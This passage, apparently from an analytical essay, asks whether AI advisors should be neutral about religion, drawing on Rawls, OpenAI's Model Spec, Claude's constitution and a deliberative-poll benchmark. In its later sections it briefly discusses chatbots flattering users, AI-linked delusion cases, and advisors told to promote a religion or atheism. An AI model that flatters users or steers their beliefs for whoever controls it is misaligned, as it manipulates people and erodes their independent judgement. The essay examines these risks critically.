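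### Neutral states and neutral companies

Liberal philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state should be neutral between religions and ways of life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls accepted that free people will always disagree about ultimate questions, so he argued that a state should justify its basic laws with reasons that citizens of different faiths could reasonably accept, rather than by appealing to the truth of any one faith. He also distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. He thought a just state shouldn't set out to favour one faith, but that its institutions would inevitably affect which faiths gain members over time, and that trying to prevent this was futile.

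The two kinds of neutrality can conflict for AI as well. Where most people are believers, an advisor equally likely to change anyone's mind would lower belief. It could keep the numbers level only by favouring conversion to a religion, which few people would call neutral treatment. A fall in belief therefore doesn't by itself show that AI advisors favour unbelief.

The Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected that Rawls's neutrality is unfair because it asks religious citizens to set aside their deepest reasons in political debate, while secular citizens can use most of theirs. If he is right, an AI that gives advice in purely secular terms is already taking a side. Raz rejected neutrality itself and thought that a state should help people lead good lives, including by supporting worthwhile options. Jonathan Quong replied in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that this treats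 adults as if they couldn't judge for themselves what is worthwhile. His reply seems even stronger against a company such as OpenAI than against a state, because the public doesn't elect companies.

These principles may not apply to companies. Rawls wrote about a society's main political and economic institutions, and he left churches, clubs and universities free to promote their own views. A Catholic publisher doesn't have to give Protestants equal space. A company that makes a product for a particular faith is like that publisher, but a company whose advisor serves a billion people looks more like a public institution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company expects AI to become "a foundational technology for society, analogous to basic internet infrastructure". If that is right, OpenAI has a weak claim to a publisher's freedom, and users of every faith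 can reasonably ask it to justify its defaults in terms they could accept.

### The argument from truth

A simpler view is that only the truth of people's beliefs matters. On this view, AI advisors give people better information and arguments than they had before, and a change of belief caused by better reasons is an improvement. A fall in religious belief would then be no more of an alignment failure than a fall in belief in astrology, and a religious revival would be just as much of an improvement if the better reasons turned out to support belief in God.

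It works well for the age of the universe, where scientists agree on how to test an answer, but much less well for the existence of God. Rawls used the term "burdens of judgement" for the reasons sensible people go on disagreeing about such questions. The evidence is complex, people weigh it differently, and how they weigh it depends on their life experience. A woman who believes she felt God's presence while her child was ill has evidence that her neighbour lacks, and no experiment could settle how much it should count.

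A defender of the argument can correctly answer that a question may have a true answer even if nobody agrees on how to find it. But that doesn't help a company decide how its advisor should behave. To excuse a shift in belief because better reasons caused it, the company would have to know that the reasons were better, and it has no test for this that the people who disagree would accept.

An AI's success in changing users' minds doesn't show that it gave them good arguments. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. John Stuart Mill noticed a related problem in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that the same causes that make someone an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. A similar problem would arise if a person's views on the soul depended on which company's chatbot came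 with their phone.

Even a change of belief for good reasons can hurt. A man who stops believing in heaven may lose the hope of seeing his late wife again, and he may also lose his church choir and most of his friends. An AI advisor can still answer him honestly, but it has reason to take some care and to notice whether he asked for an argument or for comfort.

### What the companies have promised

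OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, used to discourage persuasion of any kind. The defaults in the first version included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In OpenAI's example, a user insisted that the Earth was flat. The model was supposed to state the scientific consensus and then say that it wasn't there to persuade.

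Later versions of the Model Spec put more emphasis on truth. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models should take an objective point of view and present perspectives from any part of a range of opinion. The later versions also forbid models to help with the targeted manipulation of political views, but that rule doesn't mention religious views. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the principle "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. CEFE-AI (2026) quotes the December 2025 version, which gives an assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The consortium similarly says that it isn't trying to convert people or act as the judge of a single truth.

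These principles combine several of the five standards, so OpenAI also needs rules for deciding between them. Some rules are absolute, such as those against helping with serious violence. The rest are defaults. A model may adjust its default tone and style to hints from the user, but only an explicit instruction should change its default commitment to objectivity. A user can therefore ask for a Catholic answer, and a developer can build a Catholic advisor, but ChatGPT shouldn't start affirming Catholic doctrine just because someone sounds devout. It is harder to decide whether ChatGPT should suggest prayer to someone who has mentioned going to Mass, because the suggestion is neither a matter of tone nor a factual claim.

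OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through the hidden instructions it gives ChatGPT. That rules out a secret campaign for or against religion, but it doesn't cover an unintended slant, which the secular default appears to be. The company adds that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and it treats such behaviour as a serious bug. Because the Model Spec is public, outsiders can at least argue that a particular silence from ChatGPT is one of these bugs.

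OpenAI went further in its October 2026 report on religious requests, assigning judgments of religious truth to "individuals, religious leaders, and congregations", according to Christian Today. It also wrote that AI should help people pursue their faith while "strengthening rather than replacing human relationships and institutions". This is friendlier to organized religion than strict neutrality would be, because a person who thinks clergy are the problem would not want an advisor to strengthen them.

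Critics can also measure models against the statement. If AI should strengthen religious institutions, an answer that refers a grieving churchgoer to a therapist and a friend but not to a pastor falls short of OpenAI's own aim. Ben Palka, the Washington pastor whom OpenAI profiled, values ChatGPT most when people take what they learn from it to their church or their friends. The audits suggest that models refer people to friends far more often than to pastors.

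Sam Altman's remarks on 3 October 2026 concerned authority more than content. He wrote that he was very uncomfortable about attempts to "ascribe religious force or a surrender of human judgment to AI models" and called it "a real safety issue". Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, reads the post as veiled criticism of Anthropic. The Christian Post's *Sam Altman warns against AI gaining religious authority* (2026) notes that he didn't say what had prompted the post, and that it came two days after the Grok episode. Careful wording doesn't solve the problem he identified, because an advisor could present every view fairly and still have users who treat it as an oracle. Zheng et al. found that religious people's greater openness to moral advice from AI was partly connected with the authority they saw in it.

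The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out its principles, compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep disagreements. It says Claude should by default keep its opinions to itself on questions where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, but should state plain facts even when some people dislike them. By this rule, Claude should give the age of the universe but by default keep any opinion about God to itself. The constitution also says that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and that Claude should be wary of making the world less diverse.

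Waleed Kadous, who built the Muslim chatbot Ansari, complains that both companies' documents mostly omit religion and that secular humanism has influenced the labs far more than religious thought has. Anthropic consulted Catholic thinkers, among others, while drafting the constitution, and Kadous has attended meetings it organized with people of several faiths. Chloe Lubinski, who chairs these meetings and leads the company's research on "wisdom traditions", says that Anthropic is careful not to align Claude with any one tradition. She also says that Claude's moral formation will have a huge impact on its users, much as the characters in the Harry Potter books influence readers. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because if Claude's character influences its users, somebody has to choose what kind of influence it has.

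Berkowitz cites a New York Times report that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has discussed with religious leaders how to give models morals and whether they might be conscious. Olah considered letting models take part in something like Catholic confession, so that admitting a mistake would shape what they did next. Correia (2026), in *Empresas de IA recorrem à religião para orientar o comportamento dos chatbots*, reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft are holding such talks too. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that executives accept that laboratories can't answer moral questions about AI on their own, although some experts think turning to religion won't be so simple. Choosing whom to invite is difficult because Pagans, most Hindus and people who are vaguely spiritual have nobody who can speak for them all, whereas Catholics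 have a pope and a diplomatic service.

### The Vatican, customisable models and secular critics

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching called *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Axios reports that he warned that AI could erode human judgement, deepen inequality and make war easier. He also argues that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. If he is right, no company can escape responsibility by calling its default neutral. His argument also applies to a Catholic chatbot, which would take on the characteristics of its donors and engineers as well as those of the Church.

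The encyclical also touches on whether AI can be conscious, and the company tried to influence the Church on this question. According to The Christian Post, Olah was ready to withdraw from a Vatican event after reading an advance copy, and he and his team urged the pope's advisers to take machine consciousness more seriously. Olah did speak at the presentation. Whether a machine can have a mind is a metaphysical question, and AI companies have money and reputations at stake in the answer. Many people will also ask these companies' AI advisors about it before they ask anyone else. The advisors' neutrality may therefore be harder to trust on this subject than on the Trinity, in which few AI companies have a stake.

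Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese minister, would rather give people control over AI models than search for one fair default. She argues that people should be able to customise the models they already use and have access to smaller ones, so that mainstream models don't make their beliefs more alike. Taiwan has tried a version of this. Since 2023 its government has convened "alignment assemblies" where citizens discuss how AI should behave. Developers have used the conclusions to shape local models, including some that reflect communities' spiritual beliefs.

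Customisation addresses the complaint about consent better than any default could, because the user has chosen the slant. But many people never change a default. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. They found that participation rose sharply, although employees had always been free to join and could still opt out. Most users would probably keep whatever settings came with their AI advisor. Somebody other than the user may also do the customising. Parents could set the doubting teenager's advisor to defend the family's faith, and a government could do the same for a whole country.

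Secular critics see less need for a fix. The blog Roll to Disbelieve (2026) answers the complaint about secular bias by arguing that religious leaders can't defeat AI and want to "hold its reins so their jobs and authority remain sacrosanct". Clergy do have an interest in the outcome, as AI companies do, but that doesn't show whether the complaint is correct. The stronger secular objections are practical. A company that added religion to its answers would have to decide which religion, and users who want a religious perspective can already ask for one.

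People who know they want a religious answer can ask for one, but that doesn't help someone who might have welcomed the suggestion and didn't think of it. John Paul Kimes, a priest at the University of Notre Dame, told Axios that AI "impoverishes rather than enriches humanity" when it actively excludes religious voices. The audits support a weaker claim, that models leave religion out. An atheist who has just lost a child could also reasonably resent an unrequested suggestion to pray.

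### A yardstick from deliberative polls

People might agree on a fair process for changing minds, even if they disagree about which beliefs AI should encourage, and then compare AI's influence with that process. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries this for politics, using as its standard the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in opinion is meant to show how the public's views would shift if people had time to consider the issue properly.

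Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each person to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters spent about ten minutes on average discussing a group of the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models were instructed to act as discussion partners, not to persuade.

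Across the proposals, talking to an AI tended to move opinions in the same direction as deliberation had. The travel conversations produced no such pattern, so discussing the proposals seems to have mattered. The six models had very similar effects even though participants liked some much more than others. If this held for religion too, competition between companies would do little to make AI's influence more varied.

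Unlike deliberation, which brought people's opinions closer together, the AI conversations left them slightly more spread out, although this change wasn't clearly different from the one in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed in the deliberative polls but not with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

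Organizers could run a deliberative poll on religion by bringing together a random sample of believers and unbelievers, letting them question a theologian, an imam and an atheist philosopher, and measuring their beliefs before and after. The first obstacle would be deciding what to include in the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues admit that experts must make this choice for any deliberative poll, and that no one can make it from a "view from nowhere". Experts on tax policy at least share some facts and methods. Giving ten religions and atheism equal space in a briefing on God would already mean choosing one of the rival meanings of neutrality.

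Randomly chosen groups would include hardly any atheists in Egypt but many in the Czech Republic, so the two countries would probably produce different standards for the same chatbot. Such differences are acceptable for tax policy, which each country decides for itself, but not for a question whose answer can't depend on where people live.

Some believers would also reject the procedure. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their standard comes from Western liberal democracy and may not suit communitarian or Confucian traditions. Many Christians regard faith as a gift from God, and in much of Judaism and Hinduism practice matters more than accepting a doctrine. Believers like these might well see no reason why a weekend of discussion with strangers should determine what a chatbot ought to encourage. Unlike tax policy, which all citizens have to live under, belief about God doesn't require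 a common decision.

Using a correlation across questions also poses a statistical problem, because it shows whether AI moves opinions up and down in the same pattern as deliberation but ignores any constant difference between the two. Suppose deliberation changed belief in God by +2 points, in an afterlife by 0 and in miracles by −2, and AI changed them by −1, −3 and −5. The correlation would be a perfect 1.0 even though AI's change was 3 points lower on every question. This matters less for political proposals, because they don't all lean in the same direction. A religious benchmark would also have to compare the average changes, or it would miss the drift that worries religious leaders.

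Hewitt and colleagues don't want companies to train models to match deliberative polls, and they note that an AI could sometimes influence people better than deliberation does. For religion, a more modest test seems the most promising. After a conversation about Islam, researchers could check whether users can explain what Muslims believe in terms Muslims accept, know the main objections, and feel free to disagree with the AI. An advisor could do well on this test whatever its users ended up believing. But the test would cover only people who discuss religion with their advisor, so it would miss the widow whose advisor never brought it up.

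### Judging a shift by its cause

None of the five standards works in every case, so it makes more sense to judge a shift by its cause than by its direction. If belief fell because advisors accurately answered questions about geology and the authorship of Genesis, the systems would have done their job, although a young-earth church would still have suffered a loss. The systems would also have done their job if belief rose because lonely people asked about local congregations and got good directions.

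A shift would be an alignment failure if it came from something that neither the companies nor the users wanted. Sycophancy is the clearest example, because companies say they are trying to remove it, and it can push people into a faith as easily as out of one. The delusion cases are its extreme form. A secular slant that was a side effect of safety training would also count, even if its effect on the national average were too small for any survey to detect. Because the failure would be in the systems' behaviour, auditors could find and correct it without waiting decades for polls to change.

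Deliberate influence is a different kind of wrong. If a company or government instructed an advisor to promote atheism or a state religion, and the advisor complied, it would be aligned with the people who controlled it. Better alignment techniques would make such influence easier. Protection would have to come from outside the model, through published rules, independent audits, and a practical way for people to switch advisors.

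The secular default in everyday advice falls between these cases. Nobody seems to have chosen it, some users like it while others would prefer something else, and its effect on belief is unknown. A company that has read the audits and keeps the default can no longer call it an accident. It could defend the choice, for example by arguing that strangers shouldn't bring up God with the bereaved, but it would need to do so publicly, to users who disagree.
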